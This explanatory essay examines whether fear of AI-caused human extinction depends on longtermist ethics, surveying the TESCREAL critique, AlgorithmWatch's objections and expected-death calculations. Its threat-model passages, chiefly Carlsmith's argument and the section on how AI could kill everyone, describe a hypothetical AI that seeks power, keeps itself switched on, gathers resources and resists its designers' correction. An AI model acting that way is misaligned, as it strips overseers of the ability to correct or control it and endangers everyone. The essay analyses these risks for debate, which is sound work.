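# Whether Concern about AI Extinction Risk Depends on Longtermist Ethics

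## The claim and the terms it uses

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), by its own action or through human misuse, leads to the death of all humans. Some researchers have warned of it for decades. The warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. They also revived an older argument about why people like Coxon worry about extinction.

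Many critics think people fear extinction through AI because they are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. These critics usually conclude that anyone who rejects longtermism can set the fear aside. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024), for instance, called such fears "the echoes of a philosophy", referring to longtermism.

The usual reply is that people can object to being killed without holding any theory about the far future. Some people who fear extinction openly oppose the kind of ethics that critics attribute to them. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, differs from longtermism, but many longtermist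 arguments add up welfare in the same way.

### One event, described twice

Suppose that an event in 2045 kills everyone. The plainest description of the loss is a count of deaths: roughly nine billion people, each of whom loses the rest of a life. It is also possible to count the lives that the event prevents, meaning the children those people would have had and every generation after them. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is a critic of the recent warnings, yet he measures the largest possible loss in this way, as all the human life that would have happened before "the burn-out of the sun". (He thinks that much more mundane losses are far likelier.)

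Someone who takes a strict person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who takes an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do. Both count deaths, but the impersonal evaluator adds the generations who would never be born. The strict person-affecting view has an odd consequence. If extinction came in 2045, someone applying the view in 2026 would have to leave out every victim under about nineteen, because those children do not exist yet. The calculation therefore has to start from the people alive today and the years they would still have had after 2045, which comes to less than nine billion whole lives.

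The gap between the two counts becomes very large once probabilities are included. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it at Oxford. Its followers rely on expected value, which New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* explains with a poker hand, where it is the cash in the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it. The movement became known for recommending malaria charities on this basis, and only part of it is longtermist. If the 2045 event has a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 90 million deaths. If prevented lives are also counted, the total has no obvious upper limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this step in his "astronomical waste" argument that even a small cut in existential risk outweighs faster progress.

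It is also the step critics object to most. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, complain that once someone multiplies a 1% chance by virtually infinite future generations, no harm to people alive today can compare. Their target is strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future outweigh effects on people alive today in the most important decisions. Ordinary longtermism makes the weaker claim that the long-term future is one key priority, which need not override everything else.

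An "existential catastrophe" is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, so the term covers more than extinction. AI killing everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and AI leaving everyone alive but permanently without control over their own affairs may well be one too. Surveys often combine the two outcomes in a single question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers to that question don't show how likely they thought extinction alone was.

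Benthall asks what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction. The answer depends on how one evaluates outcomes. For a person alive in 2045, life under permanent AI rule may be bad but still much better than death. Someone who measures loss by humanity's long-term potential will rate permanent AI rule and extinction as similarly bad, since both may forfeit nearly all of that potential. So the phrase "existential risk" can imply a judgement about the far future that "extinction" does not. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that Bostrom introduced the term to cover anything that prevents a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. On that reading, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity declined to build the technology and lived on without it. This is a hostile reading by a former insider, but it shows why evidence about "existential risk" needs care before anyone uses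 it as evidence about the fear of being killed.

### What counts as longtermism

People on both sides of this dispute use "longtermism" to mean different things. Thorstad (2026), who is sceptical of the case for AI risk in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the ordinary definition, that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Müller and Spielkamp define it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, which is the strong version. The trade publication TechTarget includes a conclusion in its definition, saying that longtermists hold that the long-term future is an ethical priority and "consequently" that existential risks most deserve attention. Readers who adopt that usage will tend to see anyone who puts extinction first as a longtermist, whatever that person's reasons.

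Writers also disagree about which reasons count as longtermist. Some reserve the term for the argument that the future could hold an enormous number of good lives, so losing them would be an enormous loss. Others, including some longtermists, would extend it to anyone deeply concerned about humanity's survival, even someone who has no interest in the calculations but feels that our generation should not lose what ten thousand generations have handed down. Müller and Spielkamp also leave room for a broad sense. They accept the moral claim that future individuals matter and criticize only the mathematics that usually comes with it.

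A mother, a historian and an economist might all dread the 2045 event for different reasons. The mother fears for her own life and for the children she already has. The historian fears that every language, science and tradition will end, with nobody left to continue them. The economist is concerned because of a calculation that multiplies the event's probability by the number of future people. Only the economist is a longtermist on the narrow definition. The broad definition also includes the historian, but neither definition includes the mother.

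The critics' claim changes with the definition. If the historian counts, the claim is much easier to establish, because a great many people would mind the end of humanity itself as well as the deaths involved. But it also loses most of its force as a criticism, since minding that isn't eccentric. If only the economist counts, the criticism keeps its force, but the critics would have to show that people like the mother and the historian are rare among those who worry about AI, or that their reasons are too weak to support the worry.

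### Four meanings of "depends on"

Even with the definition fixed, the claim that concern about AI extinction depends on longtermism can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

Concern about AI extinction risk depends logically on longtermism if every sound argument that the risk deserves serious attention needs a premise about future generations. Thorstad sets out a leading version of the case for AI risk, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own, and there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems with the goals we intend than systems that lack those goals but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the systems that lack those goals will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity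 as a whole has lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

All of these steps except the last are forecasts about technology and behaviour. A longtermist and a person who cares about nobody beyond the next twenty years could agree on every forecast, or reject them for the same reasons. The last step, that the outcome would be a catastrophe, is an ethical judgement. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would deny it, for example because they think that adding people who would otherwise not exist makes the world no better. Whether that denial still has any force when the outcome includes the killing of nine billion people is a philosophical question that polls and grant records cannot settle. One sound argument that mentions only living people would refute logical dependence, so a critic who wants to establish it has to show that every such argument fails.

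Whether concern about AI extinction risk depends on longtermism is largely a matter of how strong the conclusion is. An argument that counts only living people might show that the risk deserves serious effort without supporting the much stronger conclusion that it outranks all other problems, which is the one Müller and Spielkamp attack. Thorstad also describes a dependence in the other direction. Longtermists often defend their view by pointing to existential risks, and many of them name AI as the largest this century. If the case for AI risk is weak, the case for longtermism is weaker too.

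Motivational dependence is about what moves people. The useful evidence is surveys that ask about moral views as well as fears, experiments that describe the same extinction to different groups in different ways, and the reasons worried people give when they speak freely. The critics would have a strong case if only longtermists worried and their worry faded when they gave up longtermism. Widespread worry among people who reject longtermism, or have never heard of it, would count heavily against the critics. Personal testimony helps a little. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes what members of the movement believe, drawing on experience as a member from 2009 to 2019. This is first-hand evidence about one member and weaker evidence about the rest. Public statements can mislead in the opposite direction, because people choose reasons they expect an audience to accept. The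 magazine Noema reprints the sentence on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released in May 2023 with the signatures of leading experts. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention future generations, so a committed longtermist could have signed it as easily as the mother in the example.

Historical dependence concerns where the field, its institutions and its money came from. Torres argues that AI safety began as a branch of existential risk studies, which grew out of the "TESCREAL movement", a label for a group of ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism. We can test this against founding texts, biographies and funding records. Early work on AI extinction by people with no ties to those ideologies would be evidence against it, as would large funders with other reasons for giving. In testimony on openparliament.ca,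 the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these worries go back decades, to before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger as publicity, but it doesn't show what philosophy the early worriers held.

Policy dependence can vary from one measure to the next. A safety rule that lowered the probability of the 2045 event by a tenth of a percentage point would save nine million lives in expectation, counting deaths alone, and a government could justify a large expense for it without considering later centuries. Another rule might lower the probability by one in a billion and cost a tenth of the world's income. It would save nine lives in expectation, and only an appeal to future generations could make it look worthwhile. Cost-benefit calculations can show whether a given proposal needs that appeal,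 provided somebody can defend the probabilities used.

Some of these four claims can be true while others are false. If longtermists paid for the first research on a danger that threatens everyone now alive, the historical claim would be true and the logical one false. Most people might also fear AI for their own sake, even if a particular long pause makes sense only for the sake of people not yet born.

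### Origins and truth

Critics often argue that concern about AI extinction risk is probably wrong because it came from a strange philosophy. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* describes effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism (a subculture devoted to better reasoning), at least in their popular versions, as a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. It says that the number of AI pessimists from that world is a cause for pause, but that this doesn't mean "AI is fine".

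The history of astronomy offers a good precedent. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, recalls that the ancient Stoics believed in recurring destructions of the world. He thinks that early modern readers who knew this doctrine through Seneca were therefore quick to ask, after Newton published his *Principia*, whether the solar system was stable. No modern astronomer would trust the Stoic doctrine, but mathematicians' attempts to answer the question drove much of the eighteenth century's progress in mathematics and physical astronomy. What they learned about planetary orbits did not depend on whether the Stoics were right about the cosmos.

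The origins of a claim do matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* fairly complains that the press showed little interest in where such claims come from. Outsiders cannot check a figure like that against past frequencies, since there are none, so they rely on the judgement of the person who offers it. If a hundred forecasters took their assumptions from the same few books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. Selection can also skew expert opinion. Longtermism raises the stakes of extinction without changing its probability, but people who think the stakes are enormous are more likely to spend their careers on the subject and become the experts others consult.

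Financial motives raise the same kind of doubt. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that executives warned of apocalypse just as opposition to data centres was growing, regardless of what they privately believe. Alexander replies that researchers with no company ties are just as concerned, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is the right kind of reply, because it answers a doubt about where a belief came from by pointing to people who reached it without the suspect influence. The same check works for longtermism, as long as those people did not borrow their conclusions from longtermist writers.

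If the check fails, the experts' testimony deserves less weight. That is no reason to think AI is safe, and it doesn't weaken any argument whose steps an outsider can examine. Thorstad instead objects to the argument itself, denying that anyone has shown that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. The strength of his objection doesn't depend on whether any longtermist has ever written about AI.

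## What the critics argue

The best-known statement of the critics' case is "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It is mostly about people who build AI. Gebru and Torres ask why several companies have the stated goal of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, the goal puzzles them because engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined.

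The critics argue that a family of ideologies made AGI look like an obvious thing to build. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists the evidence they used: the writings of leading figures in the movement, investigative reporting on the projects and finances that connect its organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. This is an intellectual historian's method, and it doesn't involve asking AI researchers what they fear or why.

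### Seven ideologies and their ancestor

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. Extropianism was an optimistic branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to become so much more intelligent than people that ordinary history ends, and modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread across the universe. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism complete the acronym. (Rationalism here is the subculture, and has little to do with Descartes.)

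Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle of ideologies to eugenics. In Jaiswal's account of their history, a first wave began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to "improve" human beings within a single generation. Its supporters say they have dropped the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. Transhumanism links the two waves, because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed it and the paper connects the other ideologies to it.

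This common ancestor is one reason for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. Gebru and Torres also point to overlapping membership, since Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and others fall under several of the labels. They find the same religious pattern in all seven, including a paradise to build and a doom to escape. They say the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave have survived too, and cite a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, which critics call scientific racism. Finally, the bundle has very rich supporters, including the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

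According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the label took shape while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, so this emphasis was there from the start. The emphasis on eugenics is the weakest part of the case about AI extinction. Galton also introduced correlation to statistics, and people who despise eugenics use it every day. If members of the bundle rank human beings by IQ, their own recent statements are much better evidence of it than their intellectual ancestry. The overlap in membership is more useful, because it shows that ideas about AGI could spread easily from one group to the next.

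### What Gebru and Torres say about fear

The paper focuses less on people who fear AI than on people who build it. It treats two beliefs as "two sides of the same coin": the hope that AGI that shares our values could solve all our problems, and the fear that AGI that doesn't share them would by default bring doom. Gebru and Torres stress that prominent people who warn of doom also think the possible benefits are worth the risk. They also accuse companies of co-opting safety by talking about extinction, which lets them call themselves AI safety organisations while they release unsafe products, gather power and escape blame for harm they have already done.

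Gebru and Torres could be right about all of this even if most people who fear extinction had never heard of longtermism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an explainer based on their paper, presents the paper as an answer to why people are building AGI. In the data behind the guide, Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

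Torres draws the connection more tightly in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry. Torres argues that the movement's philosophy implies that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as quickly as it can while making sure that its builders can control it. On this account, believers dread uncontrolled AGI because it would destroy the utopia they hope AGI will bring. That may describe some people well, but it fits badly with anyone who would be content if nobody ever built AGI.

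Torres sometimes claims less. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres calls the ideologies "a central reason" why companies pursue AGI, but says only that warnings of extinction emerged alongside the race. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, sensibly advises readers to examine what lies behind the claim when someone cites existential risk, without specifying what they will find.

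Salon (2024) makes the boldest historical claim. It argues that Rationalism and effective altruism first developed and promoted the story that AGI will kill everyone, and that many people who believed it went to work for the leading AI companies. It concludes that the loudest "doomers" (people who expect AI to end in catastrophe) have done more to speed up AGI than the accelerationists who openly want it sooner. If so, that record is embarrassing for people who set out to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't affect whether they were right to expect one.

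### Torres's essays of 2021

Torres had attacked longtermism before the acronym existed, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). The article opens with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, telling CNBC that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself, as it probably did on Venus. Taken literally, Tallinn's remark excludes warming that kills hundreds of millions of people and then stops. Torres objects to a moral outlook that ranks such a disaster lower because it isn't existential, and calls that outlook a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites.

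The magazine Aeon published a fuller version, *Against longtermism*, that October. Torres, a former longtermist who had published a book defending the view, now considers it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres argues that people who put the fulfilment of humanity's potential above everything else may end up harming people who actually exist.

A simple calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose the future could hold ten trillion people, and a government believes a certain war would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. The war would then save ten million lives in expectation, so the government could accept a million deaths and still count it as a success. Nobody could check the one-in-a-million figure. Many longtermists would reject the war anyway because they think we shouldn't violate people's rights even for a very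 large benefit, but the expected-value calculation doesn't take rights into account.

That argument is about what longtermism might lead people to do. It applies to policies justified only by the far future, not to the ordinary fear of being killed. Torres, who also worries about extinction, does not have to deny that this fear makes sense.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection

Michele Loi, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch position paper with Müller and Spielkamp, comes closest to a logical claim. The three say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from AI seriously, but that longtermists and effective altruists reason about those risks badly, in ways that suit Silicon Valley.

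Loi and colleagues begin with what they call technological determinism. A writer assigns some probability to AGI and then treats its arrival as settled, so the debate is about how to align AGI with human values, and nobody asks whether to build it. Their example is a 2025 essay in which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI effectively stop. The objection is a fair warning about how forecasts narrow a debate, but it doesn't apply to some of the most frightened people. Loi and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an example of pessimistic determinism. Yet in the article they cite, Yudkowsky demands that we "shut it all down", which assumes that AGI is not inevitable.

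They also accuse longtermists of false precision, since the probability of an AI catastrophe is an expert's personal judgement, not a measured frequency like how often a coin lands heads. Loi and colleagues add that this kind of modelling may favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a world without working democracies might fail to cooperate against a threat to its survival. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

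The point about probabilities is good, but it isn't specific to future generations. If an expert's 1% is a guess, it is still a guess when we multiply it by nine billion living people.

Their last objection concerns neutrality. Longtermists start from outcomes that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as human extinction, then use mathematics to give those outcomes a weight that dignity and justice can never match. Someone who believes that rights limit what we may do to people, whatever the benefit to others, cannot enter that belief in the calculation as a number. Loi and colleagues conclude that work on present harms and work on long-term risks could inform each other in theory, but not in practice while one framework is "designed to override the other".

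The critics concede that almost everyone agrees extinction is bad. If so, people don't need longtermism to object to extinction, only to rank it above every other problem.

### The distraction argument

Critics also explain the talk of extinction in ways that don't involve future generations. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender from a BBC article. She sees the warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims about how powerful AI is, and says companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploited workers. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature similarly urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

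Loi and colleagues argue that extinction would make a convenient distraction for AI companies because focusing on it costs them nothing. Profits continue if AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if it doesn't, because everyone is dead. A rule about water use or emotional manipulation, however, would cost money next year. In job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, they found substantial hiring for work on speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on effects on society. This is suggestive, but it was an informal look at two companies' vacancies at one time.

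*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the Nature editorial, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since governments will have to regulate both. It was written by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who has a stake in the debate, but the question is reasonable. The critics' best answer is that attention and research money are limited. Experiments can test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms.

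The distraction argument is about what companies gain from talking about extinction, which they could gain without employing any longtermists. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that an ideology motivates the people who give the warnings, since a true believer isn't trying to distract anybody. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the term TESCREAL critically, as Gebru and Torres do, writes in Prospect that doomers and accelerationists are both sincere. Both explanations could still be true of different people, such as a sincere researcher and a cynical publicist at the same company.

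A charge of elitism raises a similar difficulty. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes it in an account of the quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who work on alignment. The charge is that elites concentrate on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". If so, they fear for their own lives, as the mother did in the earlier example. That fear may be selfish, but it doesn't depend on concern for people who will live in a million years.

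### Sorting the claims

Zuckerman also makes the plainest attempt to tie the fear to concern for future people. He describes MacAskill as asking us to consider the countless humans who may come after us, and as arguing that if there is even a small chance AI will destroy them, preventing it should be as high a priority as fighting climate change. Zuckerman's claim is about what motivates people who accept MacAskill's argument. The table lists it with the others.

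| Critics | Claim | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Seven related ideologies, with roots in eugenics, drive the race to build AGI | Historical and motivational, mainly about builders |
| Salon | Rationalists and effective altruists first spread the extinction story and helped start the race | Historical |
| Zuckerman | Concern for countless future people makes AI a priority | Motivational |
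| Bender; Gebru and Torres | Companies use talk of extinction to escape blame for present harms | Motivational, but needs no longtermism |
| Torres, *Against longtermism* | Putting humanity's potential first could justify harm to living people | Policy |
| Loi and colleagues | Extinction outranks all other problems only through multiplication by future generations | Logical, for the ranking only |

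Loi and colleagues could make their logical claim stronger. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone in 2045 is one in a million. Counting deaths alone, the expected toll is 9,000 lives, fewer than malaria takes in a typical week. A critic who thinks the probability is this low can fairly say that anyone who shares the estimate and still makes AI the world's top priority must be giving weight to people who don't exist yet.

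But most people who worry about AI extinction risk don't share the estimate. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected loss is 900 million deaths, without counting anyone unborn. So the claim that this concern logically depends on longtermism rests on a forecast about AI, and the critics would have to establish that forecast first.

### Replies to the bundle

The most common reply to Gebru and Torres is that the supposed members of the bundle disagree sharply about AI. Their own list of its rich supporters includes Andreessen, who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Thiel, who thinks technology has stagnated and warns against a world government that might hold it back further. Yudkowsky, a leading Rationalist, wants to stop AI development altogether. Because the label covers all three, we can't infer much from it about what any one of them wants done.

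It is also rare for anyone to hold all seven TESCREAL ideologies. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan points out that an effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and Extropianism. Brennan grants that the label can help confused outsiders who come across Andreessen's or Yudkowsky's writing without knowing its transhumanist background. But Brennan thinks Torres rarely distinguishes the premises behind a conversation from the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it.

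Torres responds to the point about disagreement on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, by arguing that the two camps have more or less identical visions of the future. In Torres's view, both want a posthuman civilisation that spreads through space, but they disagree about how dangerous getting there will be. The Prospect article on Coxon makes a weaker claim, that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Gebru and Torres already allow for people who hold only one or two of the seven views. Jaiswal quotes them as saying that the ideologies drive the AGI race even though some people working towards AGI don't subscribe to those ideologies.

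This is a reasonable defence of the paper's account of the AGI race, since people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. But it does much less to explain the fear. If Andreessen and Yudkowsky share a vision of the future and only Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill us, that vision cannot be what makes him afraid. The most obvious explanation for the difference is his belief that nobody knows how to control AGI. The same problem affects Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, which finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists "ubiquitous" both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it.

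The critics could still claim that the bundle explains why both sides take AGI seriously. That is plausible and would be important, because many people who reject the warnings think AGI is a fantasy. But the relevant part of the bundle would then be singularitarianism, which is largely a prediction about machines. Someone can accept that prediction without accepting longtermism, which is a view about what matters.

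### Reading motives from texts

Gebru and Torres have shown that many people who write about AGI use the same vocabulary and cite the same authors. This is good evidence that ideas spread between groups, but much weaker evidence about why any particular person is worried.

In 2023 the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes Gebru's response that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. But Bostrom has written both about how a machine might escape human control and about how much the distant future is worth. A reader can accept the first argument without the second, so the citation alone doesn't show which of them influenced Bengio. Better evidence would be when he began to worry, what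 reasons he gave at the time, and whether he would still worry if nobody were going to be born after 2100.

Schliesser, too, associates apocalyptic thinking about AI with people shaped by longtermist philosophers, though he finds that their expectations vary widely. His comparison with the Cold War suggests another explanation, since many of the people who worked on nuclear technology then had a similar sense of impending catastrophe. He thinks we should expect such feelings once science can produce weapons of mass destruction at limited cost, given only minimal assumptions about human nature.

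## Philosophical arguments: whether the deaths of living people are reason enough

The most natural way to justify concern about AI extinction without longtermism is to argue from the interests of people alive today. The argument has five premises:

1. AI may become able to kill everyone.
2. It may do so within the lifetimes of people alive now.
3. The chance of this is not negligible.
4. People can reduce the chance at an acceptable cost.
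5. People have strong reason to reduce a real chance of dying early when they can do so at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises are true, people alive today have strong reason to reduce AI extinction risk. None of the premises is about future generations, and the argument would be just as good if everyone now alive were infertile. The first four are mainly factual claims, on which longtermists have no special authority. The last is a moral claim that few people would dispute. The conclusion is also fairly modest, since it could be true even if AI matters no more than malaria or war.

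### Whether AI could kill everyone

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause extinction. One is that people might use it to make weapons. Researchers have shown that an AI system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Similar methods might work for pathogens, and language models could guide amateurs through the steps.

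The other possibility, which gets more attention, is that an AI system pursues goals of its own. Its designers fail to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The system works out that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. It improves itself until it is far more capable than its designers, and by the time they try to correct it, they can't.

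The weapons route requires much weaker assumptions about AI, because the system needs no goals of its own. But it is hard to see how a pathogen would reach everyone. If only living people count, this makes little difference, since a pandemic that killed 7.92 billion of 8 billion people would be 99% as bad as extinction. Deaths alone therefore give us little reason to single out extinction from other enormous disasters. On an impersonal view, however, the surviving 1% could matter more than everyone who died, because they might have descendants for millions of years.

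Some sceptics worry about enormous disasters but not about an AI takeover. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, five speakers regard takeover as speculative, distant or physically constrained, and argue that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict are more credible threats. Yet AI could contribute to at least two of these threats, so the speakers may be closer than they sound to accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe through weapons.

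### How soon it could happen

The argument from present lives gets weaker the later extinction is expected. Hubinger's 2026 estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade, and most of the people who would die in that time are already alive. Carlsmith's case for AI risk covers the period to 2070, by which time much of today's population will have died of other causes.

The later extinction happens, the fewer years of life the survivors would also have left to lose. A woman who is thirty in 2026 and would otherwise live to eighty loses forty years if AI kills everyone in 2036, twenty if it happens in 2056, and none if it happens in 2080, because she would already be dead. By 2100 the youngest people alive today would be about seventy-four. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction in 2150 would hardly be a loss.

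Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that extinction from AI shouldn't dominate current priorities because it is distant and other severe threats are immediate. This is a reasonable objection if they are right that it is distant. It should matter most to people who count only those already alive, since longtermists would consider extinction almost as bad if it came a century later.

A less strict approach is to count the deaths of everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes, which Ord describes as one ground for concern. This includes people not yet born in 2026, so an extinction in 2150 would still count as billions of deaths. The approach goes beyond the strict person-affecting view but falls well short of longtermism, because it leaves out all the lives that extinction would prevent. Many people probably think about the victims of future climate change in this way.

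### How likely it has to be

About 8 billion people are alive today, which gives these expected deaths at different levels of risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 |

Road accidents kill a little over a million people a year, or roughly 24 million in twenty years. A 1% chance of extinction from AI over the same period has an expected death toll more than three times as high. The two tolls are about equal if the chance is 0.3%. If it is one in a million, the expected toll from AI is less than three days of road deaths.

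What we should do depends on how much risk we can remove. Rules that cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would save 8 million lives in expectation, but the same proportional cut to a one-in-a-million risk would save only 800. A government might still adopt cheap rules to save 800 people, but it would have no reason to treat AI as one of the world's great problems unless it also counted future generations.

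Bostrom's calculations lie far beyond that point. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, report his estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10<sup>52</sup> simulated lives. He gave this estimate a 1% chance of being correct and concluded that cutting existential risk by even one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. (His figures actually give a larger number.) If we count only people alive today, the same cut saves less than one ten-billionth of a life.

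People who count future lives can still reject Bostrom's conclusion if they don't add up welfare as he does. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise everyone's welfare to 2, or keep it at 1 and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, prefer the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. Average utilitarians always prefer to help the existing people, because that raises the average to 2, while adding new people leaves it below 1.5 however many there are.

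But average utilitarians may still have to accept Bostrom's conclusion in practice. Suppose that *N* people and animals exist whatever we do, including everyone who lived in the past, and that their average welfare is *c*. If we add *n* people with welfare *w*, the average changes by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is much larger than *n*, doubling the number of new people almost doubles the effect, as it would if we were adding up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is large enough to make extinction considerably more important to average utilitarians. Their result doesn't apply to strict person-affecting views, because their model includes how many individuals have each level of welfare but not who they are.

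Concern based on living people doesn't require great pessimism about AI. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says we will probably manage to align AI and puts the chance of doom at only a few percent. With 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance means 240 million expected deaths. The post also reports that the philosopher David Manley once gave a figure of about 30%, which would mean 2.4 billion.

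One objection is that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* go further and call it invalid to assign any probability to AI doom, because the scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms or attribute intentions to systems that cannot have them. If AI systems can't act on goals, that is a strong reason to think takeover is unlikely. But not knowing the mechanism isn't a reason to treat the probability as zero, and a government still has to decide whether to act even if it declines to estimate the probability.

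### One young man's risk

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), a pseudonymous writer, tried to show how large the risk might be for an ordinary person. The July 2022 post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) calculated the chance that a 23-year-old man in the UK would die within thirty years. It combined the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when AGI might arrive with Carlsmith's estimate of a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if AGI does arrive. It took ordinary risks from UK mortality tables.

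The result was a 3.7% chance of dying from AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else, so AI accounted for 41% of his risk of dying in that period. No single cause accounted for more than a quarter of ordinary deaths, which is how the post got its title. The 3.7% figure implies about a 47% chance of AGI by 2052 under Cotra's estimates.

A commenter called nostalgebraist found that the spreadsheet counted AI catastrophes in years when the young man might already have died of something else. Correcting this error lowered AI's share of the risk, but not dramatically.

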